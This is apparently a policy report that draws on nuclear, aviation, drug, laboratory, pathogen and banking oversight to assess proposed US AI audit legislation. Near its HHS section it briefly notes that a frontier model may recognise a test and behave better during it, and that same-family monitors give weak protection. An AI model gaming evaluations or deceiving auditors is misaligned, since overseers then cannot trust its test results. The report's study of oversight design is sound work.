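The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has little authority over the Energy Department's laboratories and weapons plants. Contractors run most of these sites, and the department writes the nuclear safety rules, inspects the contractors and fines them. In 1988 Congress added an outside check, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The board can investigate and make recommendations, which the Energy secretary must answer publicly but may reject.

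The following year, FBI agents raided the department's Rocky Flats weapons plant in Colorado over environmental crimes, and the contractor later pleaded guilty. In 2018 the department issued an order restricting the board's access to information and sites, and Congress responded by strengthening the board's legal right of access. The department's role has since grown. A May 2025 executive order directed it to approve at least three privately developed test reactors outside the NRC's licensing system, with the goal of running them by July 4, 2026.

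This record weakens the case for letting the department evaluate AI systems that it also builds and uses. S. 2938 would not even set up an advisory board to check the department's work. Adding one would cost little if the statute guaranteed the board's access from the start.

### Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design of each new aircraft, the factory's production system, and every finished plane. It doesn't have enough staff to do all the checking, so it authorizes manufacturers' employees to do much of it on its behalf. Since 2009 it has done this mainly through a program called Organization Designation Authorization. Boeing's unit under this program can inspect aircraft, certify that they are fit to fly, and judge whether parts that depart from the approved design are acceptable. Boeing pays the unit's employees and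 is supposed to protect them from pressure. These employees are closer to Boeing than an IVO would be to an AI developer, because an IVO would at least be a separate business.

The 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with new flight software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. The plane had two sensors measuring the angle between its wings and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020) says that relying on a single sensor violated an FAA requirement and a long-standing engineering principle. In October 2018 and March 2019, a faulty sensor reading triggered the software and sent a plane into a dive. The two crashes killed 346 people (Levin, *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes,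 House report says*, 2020).

The Transportation Department Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the process dealt poorly with new technology in an old design. It also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the MCAS software until after the first crash. During development, Boeing had increased the tail movement MCAS could command at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

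Under delegation, warnings also failed to reach the government. In 2016 a Boeing employee authorized to act for the FAA raised concerns inside the company, including about MCAS activating repeatedly, but did not report them to the agency, according to Business Jet Traveler's account of the House committee's investigation. The committee's Democratic staff blamed "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", along with Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness (House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020).

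Delegation may still work despite the crashes. American airlines became much safer during decades in which manufacturers' employees did much of the certification, and those engineers know the aircraft better than officials do. It failed in these cases because the FAA could no longer tell which delegated judgments needed a second look. Commerce would run the same risk with the IVOs it licensed under the FRONTIER Act.

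Congress kept delegation when it passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, but it tightened the terms:

- The FAA must approve the individuals who join a manufacturer's unit, and they may speak to FAA staff directly.
- A manager who interferes with their work can face a fine.
- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can change a plane's flight path without the pilot's command.
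- The FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates certain decisions on critical new features.
- Employees of manufacturers gained whistleblower protection, and a panel of experts had to review Boeing's safety culture.

The disclosure rule would be useful in AI, where a developer may add tools or permissions to a model after an auditor has examined it.

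### The 2024 audit of Boeing's factories

On January 5, 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of a two-month-old Boeing 737 MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight. Investigators found that the four bolts meant to hold the plug were missing. Boeing had no record of workers removing the plug at the factory, so an inspector who checked only the paperwork would not have found the problem.

The FAA completed more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers in three years, when its policy required 54. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) faults how the agency chose what to inspect. Final assembly of the 737 and 787 involved more than 6,800 processes, and inspectors often picked familiar ones. They seldom visited outside the first shift on weekdays, so they missed tasks that Boeing did at other times. Their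 database recorded which processes they had checked only when they found a violation. Boeing had data showing which areas and shifts at its 787 plant produced the most faulty work, but inspectors never asked for it when they assessed the plant's risks.

After the blowout, about 35 FAA staff spent six weeks at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, and at its supplier Spirit AeroSystems in Kansas. Boeing got about 48 hours' notice instead of the usual one to two weeks. The FAA alleged 97 violations by Boeing and 21 by Spirit, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *New Details of Boeing’s Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024). Workers lacked training or the right tools, and the subcommittee's staff learned that some inspected their own work. Boeing failed 33 of 89 product audits and Spirit failed 7 of 13, according to New York Times reporting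 cited in Axios' *Boeing 737 Max production plagued by numerous problems, FAA audit finds* (2024).

The special audit had a larger team, more time, less warning and a recent accident to guide it. Its results can't show which of these mattered most, but they do show that a high number of completed audits is weak evidence of safety. A law requiring yearly AI audits could create the same false confidence if auditors kept returning to the subjects they found easiest.

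The FAA could make Boeing take the results seriously because it controlled the company's output. It barred Boeing from raising 737 MAX production above 38 planes a month and gave it 90 days to produce a plan for repairs, according to the FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024). In 2019 the FAA had taken back the job of certifying each finished MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. The inspector general found that the FAA had set no criteria for returning these powers, and that its managers had proposed expanding Boeing's delegated functions without knowing of open investigations into pressure on the Boeing unit that performed them. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of the certificates, in alternate weeks, and in October it raised the production limit to 42 planes a month.

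### How AI differs from reactors and aircraft

Most of these failures involved dangers that engineers already understood. The NRC had published warnings about acid corrosion before Davis-Besse, and the rule against relying on one sensor was older than the 737 MAX. AI auditors have no such catalog of failures. Frontier AI is closer in this way to nuclear power in 1956, when the head of the Atomic Energy Commission's advisory panel told Congress that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment". Reactor regulators spent the next decades replacing judgment with rules, but Three Mile Island still surprised them because they had concentrated on large broken pipes and paid little attention to small faults.

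Engineers can also measure how close a machine is to danger. If the limit on a pipe leak is one gallon a minute, an inspector can check it by reading a gauge. The NRC bases its color ratings on records of how often pumps and valves break, combined into a risk estimate for the whole plant. Nobody can break an AI model down into parts with known failure rates. Backups are also less useful for AI. A second pump makes a plant much safer as long as the same event can't disable both, but a second copy of a model has every weakness of the first. A developer that uses one model to monitor another from the same family may have much less protection than it appears to.

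The third difference is that AI systems change faster. Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in January 2012 and got approval in March 2017, and even over those five years the FAA lost track of an important software change. Frontier developers release major models several times a year and alter them between releases, so a yearly audit could describe a system that customers no longer use. An auditor would have to examine how a developer decides which changes need new tests, and check a sample of those decisions. The supplemental reports in the FRONTIER Act would help only if the IVO learned of the change.

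AI auditors have one advantage over their counterparts in these industries. The Atomic Energy Commission could not melt a full-sized reactor to see whether the emergency cooling worked, so it had to draw conclusions from a nine-inch model reactor. An auditor with access to a frontier AI model can run the model itself thousands of times in a sealed environment, attack it, and disable its safeguards one by one.

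## Audit regimes run by Health and Human Services: drugs, laboratories and dangerous pathogens

Unlike reactor regulators, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can make a company test the finished product before selling it. The FDA is part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which also supervises private inspectors of medical laboratories and helps to register laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Congress has considered HHS mostly for overseeing biological risks from AI, but HHS programs already use most of the tools in the AI bills, including approval before release, licensed private auditors and emergency suspensions.

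### Drug approval and factory inspections

To get a new drug approved, a company tests it on people in stages, usually ending with trials on hundreds or thousands of patients, and sends the FDA each patient's data. The agency's statisticians can then rerun the analysis instead of relying on the company's summary. Investigators may also visit the clinics that ran the trials and the factory that will make the drug. An AI auditor would need similar access to raw test records, because a developer's summary could leave out the runs in which a safeguard failed.

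Inspectors keep returning to the factory after a drug is approved. Federal law lets them enter at reasonable times. If the owner delays or refuses an inspection, the drugs made there legally count as adulterated, and the company can't sell them. At the end of a visit, inspectors give managers a list of problems on Form 483. They then write a full inspection report, and the agency decides whether to let the company fix the problems voluntarily or take official action.

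The FDA often begins official action with a warning letter, which it publishes. The company normally has 15 working days to answer. If the answer is inadequate, the agency can withhold approval of new products from the factory, block the factory's exports to the United States, or ask a court to stop production.

These powers are hard to use against a company that many people depend on. In late 2022, FDA inspectors at an Intas Pharmaceuticals factory in India found bags of shredded quality records. Intas supplied about half of the chemotherapy drug cisplatin used in the United States. It suspended production after the inspection, and a national shortage followed in 2023. The FDA then allowed imports of an unapproved version from China. An AI regulator could face a similar problem if hospitals or power companies relied on a model that had failed its audit.

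### Vacancies, backlogs and the 2025 staff cuts

The FDA has struggled to keep enough inspectors. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) counted 621 inspections of foreign drug factories and 444 of domestic ones in fiscal year 2023, 36 percent fewer in total than in 2019. The vacancy rate among investigators rose from 9 percent in November 2021 to 16 percent in June 2024. The FDA blamed the departures on travel, which takes up to three-quarters of some investigators' time, and on pay, workload and poor training.

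GAO estimates that a new inspector may need two to three years to become fully trained, so hiring can't fill the gap quickly. The pandemic had already left a backlog of foreign factories that the FDA had never inspected or had not inspected in five years, according to congressional testimony summarized by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. GAO recommended a plan to deal with travel and workload. HHS agreed, but the recommendation was still open after the FDA's latest update in March 2026.

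More money did not prevent the decline. Drug companies have paid user fees since 1992, and a single application that includes clinical trial data now costs more than $4 million to file. GAO's *FDA* (2026) found that the agency's funding grew between 2008 and 2024, largely because of fees from manufacturers, while staffing problems reduced its capacity to inspect. Every five years, the agency and industry negotiate the drug fees and the deadlines for reviewing new products. Companies therefore have much more reason to pay for faster reviews than for surprise inspections. An AI law that relied on user fees could reserve part of the money for inspections.

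In March 2025 HHS announced that it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs, and said the cuts would spare product reviewers and inspectors. A month earlier, the administration had dismissed recently hired staff in the FDA's medical device center and within days asked some of them to return. GAO said it did not yet know what effect the larger cuts could have, and its inspection counts end before 2025, so they don't show one. Inspections could still fall even if no inspectors are cut, because inspectors depend on colleagues who arrange travel, test samples and write policy.

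### Medical software that uses AI

The FDA's review of medical software is the closest thing the federal government has to a compulsory review of AI products. By mid-2025 the agency had authorized more than 1,200 devices that use AI, most of them for reading medical images. Software generally counts as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A general-purpose chatbot may fall outside the FDA's authority even if many people ask it about their symptoms, because its developer does not sell it for that purpose.

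The evidence the FDA asks for depends on a device's risk and on whether similar products exist. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This often requires no new clinical trial. The FDA reviews new kinds of devices more closely. In 2018 it authorized IDx-DR, the first system to screen for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the image. The company had tested it on 900 patients at 10 primary care sites. The system correctly identified 87 percent of the patients who had more than mild disease and 90 percent of those who did not.

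Reviewers could judge IDx-DR from those two percentages because specialists could establish which patients had the disease. A test of whether a frontier model would help a terrorist has no equally clear answer to compare with, and the model's makers can't run a trial with real terrorists.

The FDA's rules on changes after approval are a more useful precedent. A significant change to a device normally requires a new submission, which works poorly for software that its maker retrains every few months. In 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the product. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, the tests each new version must pass, and the likely effects on patients. It can then release versions that follow the plan without a new submission, but any significant change outside the plan still requires one.

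A frontier developer could write a similar plan for routine updates, so that its auditor would know in advance which changes needed new tests. The plan could not list abilities that appear unexpectedly during training, so an AI law would also need to require a new review after any surprising test result.

### Private accreditors for clinical laboratories

The closest working model for licensed AI auditors is the system for inspecting laboratories that test patients' blood and other samples. Under a 1988 law, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), an HHS agency, sets standards for these laboratories. GAO's *Clinical Lab Quality* (2006) reported that about 36,000 laboratories doing complex tests needed an inspection every two years. Each could choose as its inspector either a state agency working for CMS or a private accreditor that CMS had approved.

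CMS's *Subpart E* requires an accreditor applying for approval to give CMS a detailed comparison of its requirements with the federal ones. CMS approves accreditors whose standards are at least as strict, and each approval may last several years. It approved the Accreditation Commission for Health Care for six years (CMS, 2023). CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025) lists seven approved laboratory accreditors. If one of them withdraws a laboratory's accreditation, the laboratory's certificate lasts up to 45 more days, unless CMS acts sooner.

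The FRONTIER Act would create a similar arrangement, with IVOs as the accreditors and Commerce in the role of CMS. But laboratory accreditors must be nonprofit organizations, and the bill doesn't require this of IVOs. Laboratories can also choose a public inspector. If AI developers had the same option, Commerce could more easily revoke a careless IVO's licence.

Private accreditation can fail badly. In 2004 Maryland officials disclosed that a Baltimore hospital laboratory had issued more than 450 questionable HIV and hepatitis results, even though the College of American Pathologists, one of the largest accreditors, had inspected and accredited it. Officials learned of the problem after a former employee complained, which is a reason to restore the whistleblower protections that the FRONTIER Act's drafters removed.

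### How often the rechecks disagree

CMS checks the accreditors' work by having government inspectors revisit a sample of accredited laboratories each year and compare their findings with the accreditor's. Laboratories get about a week's notice, according to CAP Today, the magazine of the College of American Pathologists. CMS then calculates a disparity rate, the share of all rechecked laboratories where inspectors found a serious problem that was probably present at the accreditor's visit but that the accreditor missed.

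CAP Today put the College's usual disparity rate at under 10 percent, at a time when the rate had risen above that level. At 20 percent, CMS opens a review of the accreditor's authority. A rate below 10 percent sounds reassuring, but the calculation includes laboratories that had no serious problems to find. An example in CMS's regulations shows how much this can hide. GAO reported figures in 2004 for a similar system in which the Joint Commission, a private accreditor, inspects hospitals:

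| | Sites rechecked | Sites with serious problems | Problem sites the accreditor missed | Disparity rate | Share of problem sites missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMS's example for laboratories | 200 | 60 | 38 | 19% | 63% |
| Hospitals, fiscal years 2000 to 2002 | 500 | 157 | 123 | 25% | 78% |

The accreditor in the first row missed nearly two-thirds of the failing laboratories, but it would avoid a review because its disagreement rate is just under 20 percent. Commerce should therefore judge an IVO by the share of serious problems it missed as well as by its overall disagreement rate.

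GAO's *Clinical Labs* (2006) found signs that state inspections, the standard for the recheck, also missed some serious deficiencies. If both inspectors overlook the same fault, their results count as agreement. GAO also concluded that there was too little data to know how common serious quality problems were, partly because CMS had altered its older inspection records when it changed its survey requirements in 2004.

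Rechecks can also come too late to be useful. CMS did not release its report on the accreditors' work in fiscal year 2021 until September 2025, a delay it attributed to the pandemic. A frontier AI developer would have replaced its models several times by then.

For hospitals and other Medicare facilities, CMS has tried sending observers with an accreditor's team to score the team's skill and methods, instead of inspecting the site again afterwards. CMS ran 30 such observations in fiscal year 2019, paused the pilot that August, and resumed an improved version in fiscal year 2024. The obvious weakness is that inspectors may work more carefully when an official is watching.

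Observation would still suit AI better than sampling. If six very large developers each received two IVO reports a year, Commerce would have 12 reports to check. One disagreement would move the rate by about 8 percentage points, so Commerce could learn little from it. But Commerce could send observers to every assessment and repeat the most important tests itself, if Congress gave it access to the models.

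Accreditors may also earn money by advising the organizations they inspect. The National Center for Health Research, a nonprofit, urged CMS to make Medicare accreditors disclose consulting for facilities they accredit. Private accreditors have vouched for hospitals since Congress created Medicare in 1965. CMS proposed rules on these conflicts of interest in February 2024 and issued them in June 2026, and they take effect in June 2027 (Jones, *Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services*, GAO, 2026). Congress could avoid a similar delay if the law that sets up IVOs also bans them from consulting for their clients.

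### The registration of dangerous pathogens

The Federal Select Agent Program regulates laboratories that keep any of several dozen dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax bacteria, Ebola virus and ricin. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of HHS, runs it jointly with the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service, part of the Department of Agriculture. The CDC handles threats to people, and the Inspection Service handles threats to animals and crops. At the end of 2024, 230 organizations were registered, according to the program's annual report.

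To register, a laboratory lists the pathogens it wants to keep, the people who will have access, the work they will do and the rooms they will use. Inspectors visit before the program issues a certificate, which normally lasts up to three years. The laboratory must get approval before it adds a pathogen or changes its work. The process can take years. In 2024 the program approved one application it had received in 2019.

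The FBI checks the records of everyone who will have access to dangerous pathogens and repeats the check every three years. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval. That year the FBI flagged 18 people whom the law barred from access, most often because of immigration status or a criminal conviction. A similar check could cover employees who can copy a frontier model's weights. But a records check can't detect a trusted employee's intentions. The FBI concluded that an Army scientist with authorized access to anthrax had carried out the 2001 letter attacks, although a scientific panel later said that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove it.

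Inspectors can arrive unannounced, and they carried out 196 inspections in 2024. When they find serious violations, a laboratory can agree to a corrective plan with target dates. If it declines, it has 30 days to fix the problems or risk losing its registration. The program can suspend all or part of a registration if a violation endangers health or safety, and revoke the registration of a laboratory that cannot or will not comply. It did not suspend or revoke any registrations in 2024.

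A few experiments need permission in advance, including some that would make a pathogen resistant to drugs. The program received two requests for permission in 2024, both involving botulinum toxin, and approved them. An AI law could likewise require advance permission for a short list of training projects, such as building a model specifically to design viruses, without licensing every new model.

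### The lapses of 2014 and 2015

In June 2014, a researcher at CDC's Atlanta campus used an inadequate method to kill anthrax bacteria and sent the samples to laboratories that were not approved for live anthrax, where staff handled them without the protection that live bacteria require. A colleague discovered the danger by chance when, according to CDC, they noticed growth on a plate that had been treated for only 10 minutes and had stayed in the laboratory eight days longer. The samples sent out had been treated for 24 hours, but CDC could no longer be sure they were sterile.

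CDC could not credibly investigate itself. The Agriculture Department's inspectors, who led inspections of CDC's laboratories under a 2012 agreement, sent a five-person team. Dick (2014) told Congress in *Testimony of Dr. Jere Dick* that the team found expired disinfectants, untrained staff and no single manager in charge of the response. People without approval could enter contaminated areas for at least four days after the discovery. The inspectors ordered two CDC laboratories to stop all work with the regulated pathogens.

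The outside team also found problems that CDC's own report left out. Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. inspectors find further anthrax violations, mishandling* reported that containers of anthrax were missing until the inspectors tracked them down, and that someone had left a key in the lock of a refrigerator holding anthrax. CDC published its report a day after receiving the inspectors' findings, and said they had arrived too late to mention.

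In July 2014, the National Institutes of Health found decades-old vials of smallpox in an FDA storage room on its campus. In May 2015, the Defense Department discovered that one of its laboratories had accidentally sent live anthrax to nearly 200 others over 12 years. No one is known to have become infected in these incidents. Because lapses can happen without infecting anyone, the program's record of no deaths among laboratory workers since 2003 is weak evidence that laboratories follow safe procedures.

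GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) found that the program fell short on independence, reviews, expertise, transparency and enforcement. Outside experts told GAO that inspectors spent too long counting vials, although a thief could take a tiny sample and grow more without changing the count. Inspectors also checked that a "Rob" in one record matched a "Robert" in another. They did not verify that a laboratory's method of killing pathogens worked, because the program considered this the laboratory's responsibility. Agriculture officials admitted that it was easier to check for locks on doors than for safe procedures. An AI auditor could make the same mistake by confirming that a developer has a written safeguard without trying to break it.

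The Agriculture Department also did not always follow its arrangement with CDC for inspecting each other's laboratories. In March 2015 the two agencies agreed that CDC would lead inspections of all the department's laboratories, but the department's inspectors led at least three of these inspections themselves that year. Officials told GAO they had overlooked the change. Timothy Persons, GAO's chief scientist, told the Center for Public Integrity (2017) that nobody can "be an operator last week, a regulator this week" and then go back to being an operator.

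The enforcement record partly supports this criticism. Between 2003 and 2016, the program suspended or revoked the registrations of 10 laboratories, only one of them federal. This is weak evidence, because federal laboratories made up only 13 percent of registered organizations in 2024 and a similar share in 2015. Stronger evidence is that no federal laboratory had ever paid a fine, and that the program did not refer HHS laboratories for investigation after two incidents in 2014, although it had referred others for similar failures. The department's inspector general argued that fining a federal laboratory would only move money within the government.

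The program has since improved. GAO considers all 11 of its 2017 recommendations implemented, including one for a procedure to ensure that the two agencies lead inspections of each other's laboratories. Inspection reports also arrive faster. In 2016, CDC missed its 30-day target for 27 percent of its reports, and some took more than 200 working days. In 2025, the program sent 88 percent of its reports on time, despite a 43-day lapse in funding (Federal Select Agent Program, 2026).

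This history matters for any department that would both use and audit AI. Requiring another agency to lead the audit can help, as the Atlanta inspection showed, but only if someone checks that the agencies comply.

### Which AI risks the department could judge

HHS has the strongest case for auditing AI in medical products, which it already regulates, and models that could help someone make a biological weapon. Its scientists know which steps in growing or altering a pathogen are difficult in practice, so they could write biological tests for frontier models and judge whether the answers would give real help or only repeat a textbook.

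The Select Agent Program's legal powers would be less useful. They apply to organizations that possess certain pathogens and toxins, and a model can generate instructions for making a pathogen even if its developer has no samples. HHS would need a new right of access to the model, the test records and the staff who built the safeguards.

The department's experience covers very little of the risk from cyberattacks. Since 2023 the FDA has required makers of internet-connected medical devices to show how they will protect the devices from hackers. Reviewing these plans gives the agency little practice in judging whether an AI model could break into a power company's network.

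Loss of control is even further from HHS inspectors' work. A drug has the same chemistry in a trial as in a pharmacy, but a frontier model may recognize a test and behave better during it. Drug companies have misled the FDA, and its investigators know how to look for altered records, but they have no comparable experience with a product that might itself deceive them.

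## Experiments and statistical studies: what makes audits honest and inspections effective

The accidents and scandals in these industries show how oversight failed, but not whether a different arrangement would have worked better. To learn that, researchers have to compare similar companies under different kinds of oversight. A few have done so by assigning auditors or inspectors at random, or by finding places where a law or an office move assigned oversight almost at random. Their studies cover factories, workplaces and banks, not AI.

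### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The FRONTIER Act would let an AI developer choose and pay its IVO. The best evidence on that arrangement comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories likely to pollute heavily have had to hire private auditors since 1996. The auditors visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happened when factories lost control over their auditors.

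Gujarat already had safeguards like those in the FRONTIER Act, and one the bill lacks. The regulator certified audit teams every two years and could decertify a firm for inaccurate reports. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Even so, factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost roughly 40,000 rupees to do properly at a typical textile plant. At that price, auditors probably skipped some of the measurements they reported.

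The experiment covered 473 factories, most of them textile plants, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half for a package of changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
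- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the repeated ones. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of factories still under the old system. The study's estimates give these shares of readings within the legal limit:

| | Old system | New system |
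|---|---|---|
| According to the recheck | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| According to the auditor | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Overstatement by auditors | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The package reduced false reports of compliance by 23.4 percentage points, or about 81 percent. Some audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules, so better auditors can't explain the whole change.

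A survey about six months after the last audits also found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system than in the comparison group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference, which fell to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest 1 percent of readings.

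With honest audits, the share of pollution readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts in pollution, probably because they had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close the factory or cut off its power in fewer than 10 percent of cases where its own inspectors found pollution up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 percent of cases where they found pollution above ten times the limit.

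The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomize its timing. They argue that the changes depended on each other. If factories had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still have won auditors business despite the rechecks. Without rechecks, an auditor could have collected the higher fee and continued to invent readings.

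Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated a cost of $1,300 per factory and benefits of $7,300, but they observed the system for only two years. The colleges that checked the auditors might eventually have begun to collude with them.

A small market with a few large audit firms could make auditors more honest if they have valuable reputations to protect, or less honest if they depend heavily on each client. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

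### Where inspectors look

More frequent inspections may achieve little if they go to the wrong places. During the audit experiment, the same team doubled the rate of government inspections at some Gujarat factories and assigned the extra visits at random. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) found in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* that compliance rose only slightly.

The random inspections found fewer extreme polluters than the inspections the regulator chose. Officials normally inspected half the factories less than once a year, but might inspect those they expected to be dirtiest ten times a year. The researchers used a model of these choices to estimate that the regulator's own inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. This estimate comes from a simulation, so it is less certain than the experiment's direct finding. The regulator's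 information about pollution was also poor, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

These results fit with the success of random rechecks in the audit experiment, because the two kinds of visit had different purposes. A random recheck deters an auditor from lying because any reading might be repeated. An inspector looking for a serious polluter does better by following the evidence.

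Random inspections can still work well within a high-risk group. From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in hazardous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

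Levine (2012) told a House subcommittee in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* that injuries at inspected companies fell by 9.4 percent and the cost of injury claims by 26 percent relative to the comparison group. The decline lasted at least five years, the longest period studied. By 2006, 4.4 percent of the inspected companies and 5.6 percent of the others had closed, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The study found no loss of jobs or sales, but its estimate for sales was too imprecise to rule out a fall of about 8 percent.

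The California study covered only companies with a single site and at least 10 employees. It did not measure how the threat of an inspection affected workplaces that inspectors never visited. Inspections may have worked better in California than in Gujarat because inspectors pointed out hazards that employers hadn't noticed, while factory owners usually know what their factories discharge.

The same three researchers later studied random inspections by the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). OSHA drew the workplaces from those with injury rates two to four times the national average, according to Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) found that an average inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years,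 a 9 percent reduction. They estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using statistical predictions to choose which workplaces to inspect. Choosing those with the highest expected injuries would have prevented nearly as many as choosing those where an inspection would help most.

An AI regulator could visit every very large developer, so it would have little need to choose among companies. Its inspectors would still have to decide which models, internal agents and security records to examine at each one. The evidence favors letting them follow warning signs such as incident reports, while choosing some checks at random. Inspectors need good information to choose well, however, as the FAA's inspections of Boeing showed.

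### State and federal examiners at the same banks

Government examiners can also be lenient, even when no company pays them directly. A state agency and a federal agency take turns examining many state-chartered US banks, every 12 or 18 months. A 1994 law introduced the rotation to spare banks two examinations in the same year. Because the schedule doesn't depend on a bank's condition, researchers can compare how the two agencies judge the same bank.

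*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013; journal version 2014) found that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners. State examiners then reversed some of this by upgrading banks more often. An earlier version of the study covered state banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010 and excluded those with the two worst ratings, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*. The results held when the researchers added the worst-rated banks.

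The gap was largest in the rating of a bank's management, where examiners have the most room for judgment. Much of an AI audit would require the same kind of judgment, because auditors would have to assess whether a company's managers take warnings seriously.

Banks reported more bad loans, lower profits and more capital to absorb losses under federal examiners. Some of these changes began shortly before the examiners arrived, apparently because banks were preparing for stricter examinations. An AI developer that knows the date of its audit could also make changes beforehand.

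Several findings suggest that state examiners were too lenient, rather than that federal examiners were too strict. Banks were more likely to fail if state examiners had rated them much more generously than federal examiners had. States with more lenient examiners also had higher rates of bank failure. These are correlations, and other differences between states could account for part of them.

Agarwal and colleagues found that state examiners were lenient mainly out of concern for the local economy, and were more lenient where unemployment was high. Shortages of money and skilled staff also contributed, but the researchers found no evidence that examiners were lenient in the hope of getting jobs at banks. Officials at the Commerce or Energy Department, which both promote AI, could likewise be lenient without being corrupt.

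Alternating between agencies also reduced strictness compared with the earlier system, in which both agencies examined a bank in every cycle. This is a reason not to rotate AI audits between departments, since the more lenient agency could undo part of the stricter one's work.

Strict examiners have drawbacks. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) used the same rotation to study the 2008 financial crisis. Some banks happened to have a federal examiner early in the crisis. Because the agencies were short of staff, they concentrated on banks they had already identified as troubled, so an early strict examination led to closer supervision for years.

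This closer supervision raised a bank's chance of failing by 3.2 percentage points, a large effect when only 3.4 percent of banks in the sample failed. Examiners made these banks admit more losses and cut their dividends, and closed the failing ones about a year sooner. The deposit insurance fund's loss on those failures was smaller by about 9 percent of the bank's assets, when the average loss was 23 percent. The banks also lent less, employed fewer people and had fewer branches.

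Correia and colleagues therefore describe a trade-off in which strict supervision makes bank failures less costly but reduces credit during a crisis. Other studies they review are more favorable to strict supervision. Granja and Leuz found that when Congress abolished the lenient Office of Thrift Supervision, the banks it had supervised corrected weaknesses in management and increased their lending. An AI regulator that restricts more models will also restrict some harmless ones, and we can't tell from the banking studies how many such mistakes would be acceptable.

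### When the supervisors quit

In 1983 the regional office that supervised savings banks in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Most of its supervisors resigned rather than move. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) used these resignations in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* to measure what happens when rules stay in force but few people remain to enforce them.

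When the office moved from Little Rock, 37 of the 48 people in its supervision division left. Only two of those who stayed were field supervisors, and they divided almost 500 savings banks between them. Later in the decade, regulators considered three banks per supervisor the normal maximum. According to Kandrac and Schlusche, the move was unrelated to conditions at the banks. Supporters wanted the office closer to a major airport, and Arkansas had lost the political influence that once kept it in Little Rock.

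The banks quickly took more risk. In a 2018 version of the study, Kandrac and Schlusche estimated that the banks' risky real estate investments, as a share of assets, rose by about 7 percentage points relative to those of similar banks in other regions. The affected banks also grew faster and used accounting tricks to make their capital look larger. More of them failed, and their failures cost more, partly because regulators took longer to close insolvent banks.

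To check whether the regional economy explained the result, the researchers looked at commercial banks in the same states, which had a different supervisor, and found no similar pattern. The evidence is also strong because the main rules were the same for federally chartered savings banks everywhere. But Congress had recently let savings banks make riskier investments, so losing supervisors may have done more harm in 1983 than it would have in a quieter period.

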